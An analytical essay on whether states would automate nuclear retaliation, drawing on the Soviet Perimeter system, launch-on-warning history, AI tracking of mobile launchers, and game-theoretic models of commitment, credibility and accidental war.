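Earlier warning gives leaders more time to think only if they don't use it to act sooner. Lowther and McGiffin's second alternative, for example, would use much the same intelligence to strike first. Hays fears that predictive software could suggest preemption faster than politicians can evaluate it, or turn an ambiguous signal into a premature alert.

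Using AI in many parts of the warning system could also weaken the requirement for two independent sources of evidence. Reiner and Wehsener asked what would happen to this requirement if errors built up from one deep-learning system to the next. If the same model interprets both satellite and radar data, it may make the same mistake with each.

### Defences that fire automatically

Armed forces have already let machines fire without waiting for human approval, because people are too slow in some kinds of combat. A missile skimming the sea may come into a ship's view only a minute or so before it hits. The US Navy's Phalanx gun uses its own radar to find, track and shoot at such a missile. Aegis, the Navy's larger air-defence system, and Patriot, which protects troops and cities on land, also have automatic modes. The crew decides when to switch the system on and can stop it, but does not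 approve each shot. Specialists call this having a human "on the loop". According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon had adopted the phrase by 2019, partly because human approval was also too slow for cyber defence.

These systems have killed people on their own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Armed forces kept the automatic modes anyway, because a defence that reacts too slowly cannot stop an attack.

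An interceptor has to arrive before the enemy missile does, but a retaliatory strike does not stop the incoming warheads. It deters by being certain, and it can be just as devastating a day later if the weapons and the means of ordering their use survive. A navy can test Phalanx by firing it at target drones repeatedly and counting the misses, but nobody can rehearse the response to a real nuclear attack. Mistakes in retaliation are also more dangerous, because they could start a nuclear war, while a mistaken interception kills an aircrew. The history of automatic defences suggests that armed forces will accept automation when delay is fatal, tests are realistic and mistakes do limited damage. Automated launch fails the last two conditions, and it meets the first only if the state's forces are exposed.

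### Launch on warning since 1979

American officials argued in the 1970s and 1980s about launching missiles within the same half-hour. According to War on the Rocks, the United States adopted a launch-under-attack posture in 1979 that required Minuteman missiles to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning, and later extended it to submarine missiles. In declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019), insiders including the White House adviser William Odom criticised the posture. President Reagan nevertheless signed a directive that included launch on warning in its criteria for war planning.

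The case for letting a computer decide was stronger in missile defence. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, aimed in part to destroy Soviet missiles in the first few minutes of flight, while their engines were still burning. That left too little time for a president to take much part in the decision. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel in 1985 because he believed that nobody could trust software whose first realistic test would be a war. The United States never built the space-based system, but cost, technical difficulty and the end of the Cold War all counted against it, so its cancellation is weak evidence of whether leaders would have accepted the automation.

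Military researchers also tested the AI of the time on nuclear targeting. In the late 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment turned intelligence about Soviet missile launchers into plans for B-2 bomber crews, as CSIS recounts. The project had no authority to launch anything.

The US prompt-launch posture remained in place after the Soviet Union collapsed. As a presidential candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes of warning an "unnecessary vestige" of the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive, but successive administrations kept it. After four decades of worry about short warning, a US president may have to approve a launch in a great hurry, but the United States has no machine that can launch by itself. That counts against the idea that time pressure leads quickly to automation, but the United States is only one country, with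 unusually secure submarines, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter in the same period.

### When one side's speed shortens the other's time

Automation could spread because each state fears being slower than its rival. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes how automation speeds up war, how the fear of losing quickly then encourages rapid responses, and how rivals race to acquire the same technology. An automated launch system shortens the time between one side's alarm and its launch, so the other side has less time to explain a mistake or move its forces out of danger.

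A simple game shows when this would lead both sides to automate. States A and B each choose whether to keep a human decision or automate. Each automated system adds an expected harm *c* from accidents to each state, because an accidental nuclear war would hurt both. If only one state automates, it gains *g* from being faster and its rival loses *v* from being slower. Each cell lists A's result first, then B's.

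| | B keeps a human decision | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a human decision** | 0, 0 | −*v* − *c*, *g* − *c* |
| **A automates** | *g* − *c*, −*v* − *c* | −2*c*, −2*c* |

If B leaves the decision to humans, A gains by automating only if *g* is greater than *c*. If B automates, A does better by automating too whenever *v* is greater than *c*.

If *c* is 2, *g* is 1 and *v* is 5, neither state wants to automate first, since doing so alone would leave it with −1 instead of 0. But if A comes to believe that B has automated, A expects −7 if it keeps a human decision and −4 if it automates too. Both may then automate and end up with −4 each, although both would have preferred 0. A false rumour would be enough to start this. If *g* were 3, each state would do better to automate whether or not the other did, so no rumour would be needed.

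Suppose A moves more of its missiles onto submarines, so that being slow harms it less and its *v* falls to 1. Against an automated rival, A now expects −3 if it keeps a human decision and −4 if it automates, so it has no reason to automate too. A can make this change without a treaty and without trusting B. The move also reduces what B could gain by being faster, because a quick attack would destroy less. The feedback stops when *g* and *v* are both smaller than *c* for both states.

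Lowther and McGiffin's plan to put an adversary in equal danger would, by contrast, deliberately raise the adversary's *v*. They hope the adversary would then negotiate, but it might automate instead.

Leaders would have to estimate all three values and could get them wrong. Progress in AI could also change the values themselves. More reliable systems would lower *c*, and systems that helped an enemy find hidden submarines would raise *v*. Both changes would make automation more tempting, even for states that have so far had no need to hurry.

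## Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

A state that can wait before retaliating has little need for a fast machine, but it may still want one that would survive an attack. Retaliation can fail because the enemy destroys the weapons, or because it kills or cuts off the leaders who could order their use, which is called decapitation. Suppose half of a country's missiles survive a surprise attack, but only 2 per cent of those receive a valid order. The country then fires 1 per cent of its original force. An automatic system that got the order to 80 per cent of the surviving missiles would raise this to 40 per cent.

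A. S. Kalashnikov, a Soviet missile tester who sat on a technical committee of the Defence Ministry, calculated that only about 2 per cent of Soviet missiles could launch after an all-out American strike. Two Soviet research institutes had estimated 6 and 10 per cent. In a 1993 interview in *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, a declassified collection of testimony, Kalashnikov blamed the command and communications system.

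Even a cautious government could find automation attractive in this position. Suppose its leaders put the chance of a surprise attack at one in a hundred each year, and think guaranteed retaliation would halve it. An automatic system would make them safer as long as its chance of starting a war by mistake was below one in two hundred a year. Leaders who put the chance of attack at one in ten thousand would need a system a hundred times more reliable. Whether a particular system is a reasonable precaution or a reckless gamble can therefore depend on how likely a government thinks an attack is.

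### What Soviet leaders were afraid of

Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe, according to the historian David Hoffman in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry, later said that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. He said his department regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and organised night shifts so that somebody was always on duty. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon study based on interviews with former Soviet officials, includes his remarks.

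General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the General Staff, told Hines and colleagues that the engineers first worked on making it impossible for anyone to launch a weapon without authorization, and only then on guaranteeing that the weapons would be launched when needed. The engineers sent orders by telephone, radio and other channels at once, and later added missiles that could transmit the launch signal from the air.

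### Perimeter, step by step

This work produced Perimeter. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, had the job of perfecting the system, and it went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Most of what outsiders know about its operating sequence comes from Yarynich, who described it to *Wired* in 2009.

Perimeter stayed largely dormant in peacetime. A high official had to switch it on during a crisis, and it then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected an attack, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, somebody could presumably still give the order, so the system shut down if no further explosions followed for a while. If the links had failed, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. The Center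 for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising the *Wired* article, describes this person as a single man with a launch button.

The people in the bunker would launch command rockets, which would broadcast launch codes to the remaining missiles from high above the country. Kataev said that each command rocket served a particular cluster of silos. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that the silos holding the command rockets could withstand 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary missile silos.

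On the scale of six degrees, Perimeter is pre-delegation with an automatic lock. A submarine captain with sealed instructions could in principle open them too early, but the officers in the bunker would have no authority until the sensors indicated an attack and the link to Moscow went dead. This suited leaders who wanted guaranteed retaliation but did not want their officers to be able to start a war. It also limited what the officers could contribute, because without contact with Moscow they would know little about the attack beyond what the sensors reported and might have no independent way to discover that the sensors were wrong.

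Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard against hasty decisions. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. This is probably the best argument for automating retaliation, and a cautious leader could accept it. But the Soviet Union also kept the ability to launch before enemy missiles landed. Korobushin said that radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and that the order to fire could then reach every launch site in 13 seconds. It is therefore hard to tell whether Perimeter would have made leaders more patient.

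### Did the fully automatic Dead Hand exist?

Many writers use "Dead Hand" as a nickname for Perimeter, but some of the Soviet witnesses used it for a different design, in which the sensors would launch the command rockets without anyone in a bunker. The witnesses disagreed about whether this automatic trigger was ever built. In 1993 Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, publicly described a "dead hand" with a command bunker south of Moscow that the Kremlin could activate with a coded instruction. The Independent reported that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but possible.

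| Witness | Position | Testimony about the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, December 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | It was in place but switched off, and leaders would activate it only in a crisis |
| Kataev, June 1993 | Former Central Committee adviser | It was one of two ways to launch the command rockets, and a leader had to unblock it first |
| Viktor Surikov, September 1993 | Missile designer | He designed it, but the military leadership rejected it and nobody built it |
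| Danilevich | General Staff planner | The Soviet Union explored such systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable |

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that several interviewees said the automatic trigger had been deployed. Those accounts are not fully independent, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office and Kataev joined in. Surikov also told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the design on the advice of Korobushin, who is the main witness for the trigger.

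Another general told the interviewers that Danilevich knew more than Korobushin about strategy, but whether a trigger existed is mostly a technical question, and Korobushin had run the control systems. All four men were recalling secret work years later, and the records of Korobushin's and Surikov's interviews are based on notes. The trigger was probably rejected, since that fits the accounts of Danilevich, Surikov and Yarynich, but nobody has published a Soviet document that settles the matter.

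The best evidence that Perimeter outlasted the Soviet Union is a 2011 statement by General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, that it was on combat duty. Geist and Lohn noted in 2018 that Russian state media had repeatedly claimed the system uses some form of AI. Those claims are weak evidence, since state media have an interest in making Russia's retaliation sound certain. Neither Karakaev's statement nor the media claims establish whether officers in a bunker still make the final decision.

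### Could AI find the missiles?

Perimeter would have transmitted the launch order but not protected the missiles from American warheads. AI could revive the fear of losing the missiles themselves by helping an enemy find the submarines and mobile launchers that states expect to survive an attack.

Mobile launchers are hard to destroy because the enemy has to find one, and it may then drive away while the enemy's weapon is in flight. If a launcher can travel at 20 kilometres an hour in any direction, after ten minutes it could be anywhere within about 3.3 kilometres of where the enemy last saw it. After thirty minutes the radius is 10 kilometres, and the area is nine times as large.

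RAND modelled this problem using the limits of sensors and image processing, the speed of the weapons and the radius within which each would destroy a launcher. With a ten-minute flight time, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads to cover one launcher. Submarine-launched Trident missiles carry both types. Covering a hundred launchers would take 300 W88s or 500 W76s, even if the attacker fired knowing where every launcher was. One or two warheads per launcher could be enough with cruise missiles launched from nearby, and conventional weapons might be enough from a few minutes away.

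The result suggests that better image recognition alone would not make mobile missiles easy to destroy, because the attacker also needs weapons nearby or many warheads. This result is hard to check because Geist and Lohn took it from unpublished RAND research and do not give the assumed speed of the launchers. The attacker would need fewer warheads if its weapons could receive new coordinates in flight or search for the launcher as they arrived, and AI could help with both.

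To prevent retaliation, an attacker also has to destroy nearly all of its target's launchers. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and the chances are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of ten launchers but only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all of a hundred. At 99 per cent for each launcher, the chances rise to about 90 per cent for ten launchers and 37 per cent for a hundred. Improvements in tracking that would barely worry a large nuclear power could therefore be decisive against a small one. But the chances may not be independent, because a decoy design that works against the attacker's software once may save many launchers.

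Recent analyses contain more evidence of worry about tracking than of a working ability to track nuclear forces. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a Chinese study that found China and Russia increasingly concerned about American tracking of their mobile launchers. It also cites a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could expose American submarines and proposed a road-mobile missile as a remedy. Analysts on each side thus doubt that their own country's forces can stay hidden, and the American proposal relies on the same kind of mobility that Chinese and Russian planners have started to doubt.

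In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, an early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. The attacks showed that a country without nuclear weapons could hit parts of a nuclear force from close range, where such a force was also most vulnerable in RAND's model. The drones did not threaten Russia's whole arsenal, however, and bombers on an airfield are much easier to find than a submarine.

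### Why a rumour may be enough

A government usually cannot find out whether its enemy can track its missiles. An enemy that can track them has good reason to hide it, because the government would respond by changing routes, jamming sensors or building decoys, while an enemy that can't may want the government to believe it can. The government can test its own defences, but only against a guess about what the enemy can do.

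This is why the Alarmists at RAND's workshops worried even about tracking systems that worked poorly. Geist and Lohn thought that a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that worked. An enemy with a working system can win concessions without firing because the target knows its launchers are vulnerable, but an enemy whose system nearly works may try a disarming strike and discover that some of the launchers survived.

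Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise warn that the mere impression of such a capability could undermine deterrence and push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert. They cite Geist and Lohn for the point about impressions, so the two works are not independent. After studying eight technologies, Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues similarly advised the US Air Force, in *Disrupting Deterrence*, to examine how rivals perceive a technology before examining the technology itself. They also found that a single technology typically contributes to a failure of deterrence but does not cause it. A rumour about AI tracking would probably do the most damage in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack.

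A state that fears losing its missiles also needs a different kind of automation from one that fears decapitation. A system like Perimeter acts only after detecting explosions, and by then any launcher the enemy has found has been destroyed. To avoid losing the launcher, the state has to fire or move it on warning, and an automatic system that fired on warning would have no explosions to confirm that the attack was real. Even this may not save a submarine, because its crew may have no warning before an enemy torpedo hits. Better AI tracking could therefore make leaders more afraid of losing their missiles while making the safer form of automation, which waits for explosions, less useful to them.

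### Poseidon: a machine that delivers the weapon

Russia has also used autonomy to get a weapon past the enemy's defences. In November 2015 Russian television showed a slide about Status-6, the nuclear-powered underwater drone now called Poseidon. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. The drone would carry a very large warhead from the Arctic to the American coast and steer itself around anti-submarine defences. President Putin announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under nuclear power.

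Geist and Lohn think Russia probably meant Poseidon as a last-resort means of retaliation, in case American missile defences stopped everything else. Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon, which suggests that rivals may not be reassured when a government makes its own retaliation more certain.

Poseidon navigates autonomously, but a person can still decide whether to release it. An ordinary ballistic missile also guides itself once people have decided to launch it. Poseidon would count as a case of preset launch only if Russia left it at sea with instructions to attack if it lost contact with Moscow, and Geist and Lohn describe no such plan.

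The boundary is less clear in practice because the drone is slow. The 2015 slide listed a range of up to 10,000 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so its longest voyage would take more than two days. Leaders might agree to a ceasefire in that time and then be unable to recall the drone.

### The most exposed states

The United States and Russia have the largest arsenals, so an attacker would have to destroy hundreds of weapons at about the same time. Distance also protects the United States, as do its submarines, which can easily reach the open ocean. But Kalashnikov said that the Americans detected and tracked Soviet submarines as soon as they entered open water, which helps explain why the Soviet Union relied so heavily on land-based missiles.

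Britain normally keeps only one of its four missile submarines on patrol, so an enemy that could reliably find that submarine could remove most of the country's nuclear deterrent by sinking it. Automating the decision to retaliate would not help, because a sunken submarine cannot launch its missiles, whether the order comes from a machine or from the prime minister's letter of last resort.

China has more room and a growing number of silos and mobile launchers, but nearby US bases and allies reduce the protection it gets from distance. India and Pakistan are neighbours with small arsenals. In May 2025 India struck the Nur Khan air base, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres, with a supersonic BrahMos missile. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile was nuclear. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant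 incentive to use more AI. However, Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, and one missile could not have destroyed its arsenal. A large attack on its command centres and launchers would be a much harder test.

North Korea probably has the strongest motive to automate, and Johnson expected it to be among the first to do so. It has few weapons, no proven fleet of missile submarines, enemies just across the border and a ruler who may distrust his officers. Its 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not mention a machine, and officers could carry out the strike on orders given in advance. But a government afraid of decapitation has already promised that retaliation would not depend on its leader's survival.

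### Other ways to protect retaliation

Most alternatives to automation protect either the weapons or the order to use them, so a state worried about both may need more than one alternative.

| Measure | Protects the weapons? | Gets the order through? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile launchers | Yes, unless the enemy can track them | No | They need space, guards and reliable communications |
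| More silos | Partly, by giving the enemy more targets | No | Rivals may see preparation for a first strike |
| Submarines | Yes, better than anything else so far | Only with good radio links or standing orders | Cost, and access to deep water |
| Dispersed leaders and spare command posts | No | Yes | An enemy may find the posts |
| Pre-delegation to officers | No | Yes | An officer may fire without good reason |
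| Launch on warning | Yes, if the state fires in time | Yes, while leaders are alive | A false alarm could start a war |
| Automation that waits for explosions | No | Yes | Faulty sensors, with no leader able to correct them |

The Soviet Union could have protected its missiles much earlier. Kataev said that a design bureau proposed mobile missiles in the early 1960s as an answer to accurate American warheads, since accuracy is little use against a target whose position is unknown. Marshal Grechko, the defence minister, rejected the rail-mobile version and disbanded the committee that had supported it. His decisions delayed development of this safer remedy by ten to twelve years, while Soviet fears of a first strike persisted. Mobile missiles eventually removed the vulnerability.

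Su and colleagues report that China has built more silos, that India stores some missiles in canisters, possibly with warheads already attached, and that Pakistan is developing missiles that carry several warheads each. They also describe states keeping or perhaps adopting launch on warning, but have not seen AI directly linked to those efforts. The fear that AI will expose nuclear forces has so far led to more weapons and quicker human decisions, with no public sign that machines are taking over launch decisions. Some of these measures create new dangers, because a missile with its warhead attached is quicker to fire and easier to misuse.

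Rivals could also agree to keep certain weapons out of range of each other's mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn propose verifiable agreements of this kind because RAND's calculation suggests that the launchers are safest when the enemy's weapons are far away. Inspectors can count missile bases more easily than they can examine tracking software. But keeping weapons out of range would be hard for India and Pakistan, which share a border, and inspectors would struggle to find drones that fit in a lorry.

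The closest alternative to a machine for retaliating after a decapitation strike is a trusted officer. Officers can notice that the explosions were an accident, or that the radio is broken while the capital is still standing. They can also refuse to fire, which reassures a leader who fears an accidental war but worries one who depends on certain retaliation. A ruler who distrusts his officers may not want to give them that choice in peacetime. He could still copy Perimeter's arrangement, in which the machine gives officers the authority to fire only after an attack seems to have happened, and they then decide whether to use it. That would give him much of the protection he wants from automation, though he would still have to trust a few people in a bunker.

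## Whether an automatic threat is more believable

The officers in Perimeter's bunker could have refused to fire, and an enemy might have counted on that. A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would bring further disaster on the country that made it. A machine that retaliates without human approval might remove that doubt, so a government could want one even if it had secure submarines and plenty of time to decide.

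### A threat that nobody would want to carry out

Suppose a challenger is deciding whether to attack, for instance by seizing a small ally of the defender. If it attacks, the defender can concede and lose 10, or retaliate and lose 100, because the challenger will then strike back. The challenger gains 10 from the attack either way, but loses 200 from any retaliation.

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
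|---|---|---|
| The challenger holds back | 0 | 0 |
| The challenger attacks and the defender concedes | +10 | −10 |
| The challenger attacks and the defender retaliates | 10 − 200 = −190 | −100 |

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting with the last choice. Once the attack has happened, the defender loses 10 if it concedes and 100 if it retaliates, so it concedes. The challenger can predict this. It expects to gain 10 by attacking and nothing by holding back, so it attacks. Even repeated promises to retaliate do not change the choice the defender will face after an attack.

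Now suppose the defender first installs a machine that retaliates against any attack and that nobody can switch off. The challenger gets −190 if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't, so it holds back. The defender ends up with 0 instead of −10 because it gave up the option of conceding. It also doesn't lose the 100 it would have lost by retaliating, since the machine never has to fire.

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this tactic. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) calls it relinquishing the initiative and gives the example of striking Japanese railway workers who sat down on the tracks, which left the train drivers to decide whether anyone would get hurt. His 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment* compares it to an army that burns the bridge behind it to show the enemy that it cannot retreat.

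Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Out of the Loop*. Other ways to make a nuclear threat more credible, such as putting missiles on high alert or giving officers authority to fire, still leave the final choice to a person. A computer would carry out its instructions even if the result was ruinous. An aggressor could exploit this too. In their example, Russia invades Estonia and announces that its computers will launch a nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. NATO must then decide whether to defy the threat, although Russia started the war.

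The game applies only when the defender would rather concede than retaliate. Schelling pointed out that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. A commitment device is therefore more useful to a government protecting allies or distant territory than to one protecting its own cities.

### How much belief is enough

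The challenger does not have to be certain that the defender will retaliate. If it puts the chance at *p*, it expects 10 − 200*p* from an attack, which is less than zero when *p* is above 5 per cent. In general, the challenger holds back when

chance of retaliation > gain ÷ punishment.

Schelling assumed that a punished attacker also loses what it gained, so his threshold is slightly different. It is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the punishment, which here is 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8 per cent.

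Suppose the challenger sees a 20 per cent chance that a human leader would retaliate. It expects −30 from an attack, a gain of 10 minus an expected loss of 40, so it holds back. A machine that made retaliation certain would lower the expected payoff to −190, but the challenger would hold back either way. Automation changes its decision only when the credibility of the human threat is below the threshold for deterrence and that of the machine's threat is above it.

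| Gain | Punishment | Threshold | Effect of raising the chance of retaliation from 20 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 5% | None, because the challenger already holds back |
| 60 | 200 | 30% | The challenger now holds back |
| 10 | 25 | 40% | The challenger now holds back |
| 250 | 200 | Above 100% | None, because the challenger attacks anyway |

The gain is how much better attacking turns out than holding back, so it can be very large for a ruler who expects to be overthrown if he does nothing. He may attack whatever the threat. Schelling similarly distinguished burglars who steal for money, who are deterred by the prospect of prison, from burglars who steal for fun.

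Denis Healey's remark that 5 per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, which Geist and Lohn quote, matches the table's first row. The figure was a politician's impression, but if it was roughly right, automation would have added little deterrence against a Soviet attack. The Europeans, who he thought needed 95 per cent, had to consider what would happen to them if deterrence failed. A 20 per cent chance of American help would have left them with an 80 per cent chance of facing the Soviet army alone. On Healey's figures, automation would therefore have been more useful for reassuring allies than for deterring enemies.

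But allies would also share the danger of an accidental war, and there are other ways to reassure them. Schelling's main example was the garrison in West Berlin, which included about 7,000 American troops. They could not have defeated the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of a war. The garrison made the American commitment more believable while the president kept control of the nuclear weapons.

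### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn described an extreme automatic threat, the doomsday machine, in a passage from his 1960 book that was reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, the United States would bury a device capable of killing everyone on Earth and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors around the country. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, it would set off the device. Kahn wrote that, apart from problems such as coding errors, this seemed to be the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack.

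He then extended the idea to lesser provocations. The United States would give the computer good information about world affairs and publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would destroy the world if it detected a violation. But the Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. In the small game only the defender can commit itself, but if both sides can, each may commit before learning that the other has, and neither can then back down.

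According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first three, but he rejected it mainly because it was not controllable enough. Even if it gave deterrence the best possible chance of working, he wrote, a failure would kill "too many people" and kill them "too automatically". He thought it would be unacceptable even under human control, because a few individuals could then end the world.

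Kahn had worried that some colonel would read about the machine and draw up a requirement for one, but to his surprise everyone rejected it. He thought most decision-makers would rather surrender or run a large risk of surprise attack than acquire one. His former RAND colleague Daniel Ellsberg writes, in a book excerpt published by WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, that the director Stanley Kubrick borrowed the machine from Kahn for the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

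This reaction is only partly relevant to automated launch today. Kahn also described a "Homicide Pact Machine", which would automatically make each side destroy the other after any attack. It resembles current proposals more closely because it fires ordinary weapons at the enemy and does not kill its owners directly. Kahn noted that practical people preferred being killed by the other side to being killed by their own equipment. He considered the homicide pact dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

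### The price of accidents

A machine that prevents attacks may also start a war by mistake. Delegation pays only if

fall in the chance of attack × loss from an attack > added chance of a false launch × loss from a war.

Suppose that an attack would do the defender 10 units of harm and a war 100, and that the machine cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 1 per cent to zero. The machine then prevents 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units of expected harm a year. If a false launch would start a war, the machine loses this whole benefit when it raises the yearly chance of a false launch by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. Over thirty years, that added risk amounts to about a 3 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake.

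No government could learn from experience that its system's chance of a false launch was below one in a thousand per year. To be 95 per cent confident of that, engineers would have to watch the system run for about 3,000 years without a false launch. Simulations are much faster, but engineers can simulate only situations they have thought of.

If the attack would destroy the country, both losses are 100. The same one-point fall then reduces the expected loss by 1 a year, so the defender can tolerate an added accident risk of 1 per cent, ten times as much as before. Automation is therefore more attractive to a state that fears for its existence than to one worried about a disputed island. But rivals are less likely to doubt that a state facing destruction would want to retaliate, so a system that can survive an attack is more useful to that state than a binding commitment to retaliate.

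The condition is too favourable to the machine when some attacks still happen, because it assumes the defender loses the same amount in an attack whoever is in control. In the small game, a human leader would concede and lose 10, but the machine would retaliate and the defender would lose 100. Suppose the machine cuts the yearly chance of attack from 2 per cent to 1. The expected loss from attacks then rises from 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 to 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the defender is worse off even if the machine never makes a mistake. With these losses, the machine has to prevent more than nine attacks in ten to reduce the expected loss.

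Schelling observed that a promise burdens whoever makes it when it succeeds, while a threat does so when it fails. A threat can fail even against a rational opponent if the threatener has misjudged what the opponent wants, or if the opponent has not heard the threat or can no longer comply. Schelling advised making the smallest threat that would work. If any chance of retaliation above 5 per cent deters the challenger, a machine that retaliated only one time in ten would be enough. If the challenger attacked anyway, the defender's expected loss would be 19, rather than the 100 it would lose if retaliation were certain.

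A smaller threat may also cause fewer accidents. Schelling compared this to a watchdog that is more likely to bite innocent passers-by if it is more ready to bite intruders. However, a government does not need to build a machine that decides at random, because human leaders are already unpredictable. They can make what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, meaning that they do not fully control whether it is carried out.

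### What better AI would change

Better AI could help most by reducing false launches. In the example where the defender loses 10 in an attack, a machine that starts a war by mistake once in 500 years causes an average loss of 0.2 a year, twice its benefit. If better software cut such mistakes to once in 5,000 years, the loss would fall to 0.02, well below the benefit, provided that the machine prevented every attack. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that AI could also increase the danger, because hackers might get into the system and people may not understand how a learned system makes its decisions.

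AI progress could also make rivals more willing to believe that a state has automated its launch decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz think recent advances make such a claim technically plausible. AI would do little to change the losses from an attack or a war.

Better judgement might weaken the threat. The machine in the small game deters the challenger because it retaliates even when the country would lose less by conceding. Like a human leader, an AI that could weigh the consequences after an attack, and was designed to protect the country, would concede and lose 10 rather than retaliate and lose 100. A fixed rule is therefore a firmer commitment. A system with better judgement would be less likely to start a war over a misunderstanding, but a rival could hope that it would also be more willing to concede.

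### Surprise attacks and crises

The small game suggests why Geist and Lohn thought that automatic retaliation was good for first-strike stability but not for crisis stability. In quiet times the challenger is safe as long as it does nothing, so a machine that is certain to retaliate gives it a strong reason to do nothing. But deterrence also depends on what Geist and Lohn call reassurance, which means convincing adversaries that they will not be attacked if they refrain from provocation. That is hard to do with a machine that may misread a crisis.

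Suppose the challenger believes the machine has a 10 per cent chance of firing at it by mistake before the crisis ends. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × 200 = 20. If it thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of disabling the machine by striking first, its expected loss from striking is only 0.05 × 200 = 10, so it may strike even though it has nothing to gain from the defender. If the chance of a false launch were 1 per cent, the expected loss from waiting would be only 2, and the challenger would hold back. A machine that was certain to survive an attack would remove the temptation to strike first, but both sides would still face the risk of a false launch.

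During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy made a threat that sounded automatic. On 22 October 1962 he announced that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Schelling thought the announcement made a full-scale war after a single nuclear explosion somewhat more likely, because officials would have taken it as policy. But if a missile had been fired without Moscow's approval, Kennedy could still have changed his mind, while a machine following the same rule would have launched the full retaliation.

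### Whether a rival could tell

In the small game, the challenger sees the machine before deciding whether to attack. A real government would find it much harder to see such a machine. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically". Schelling suspected that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles then that he could launch at Washington.

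A state that bluffs successfully gets the benefit of an automatic threat without the accidents. Suppose again that preventing attacks is worth 0.1 a year, and that a real machine would start a war by mistake once in 2,000 years, an expected loss of 0.05 a year. The machine is then worth 0.05 a year, while a successful bluff is worth 0.1. Rivals can do this calculation too, so they have good reason to doubt any state that says it has automated its launch decisions.

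A state can't easily prove that the machine exists without weakening it. Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to keep the source code secret because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Schelling made the general point in 1960 that evidence that a threat is real may help the other side defeat it. A government that let its rival inspect the program could still replace it the next day.

The rival also has to believe that nobody will stop the machine. Schelling expected that the Soviets would always suspect the Americans of finding a way to give them "one more chance". If the machine has an off switch, the defender's leaders can use it after an attack, so they again face the choice between a loss of 10 and a loss of 100. Removing the switch would make the threat convincing, but it would also make accidents more dangerous, because the leaders could not stop a false launch.

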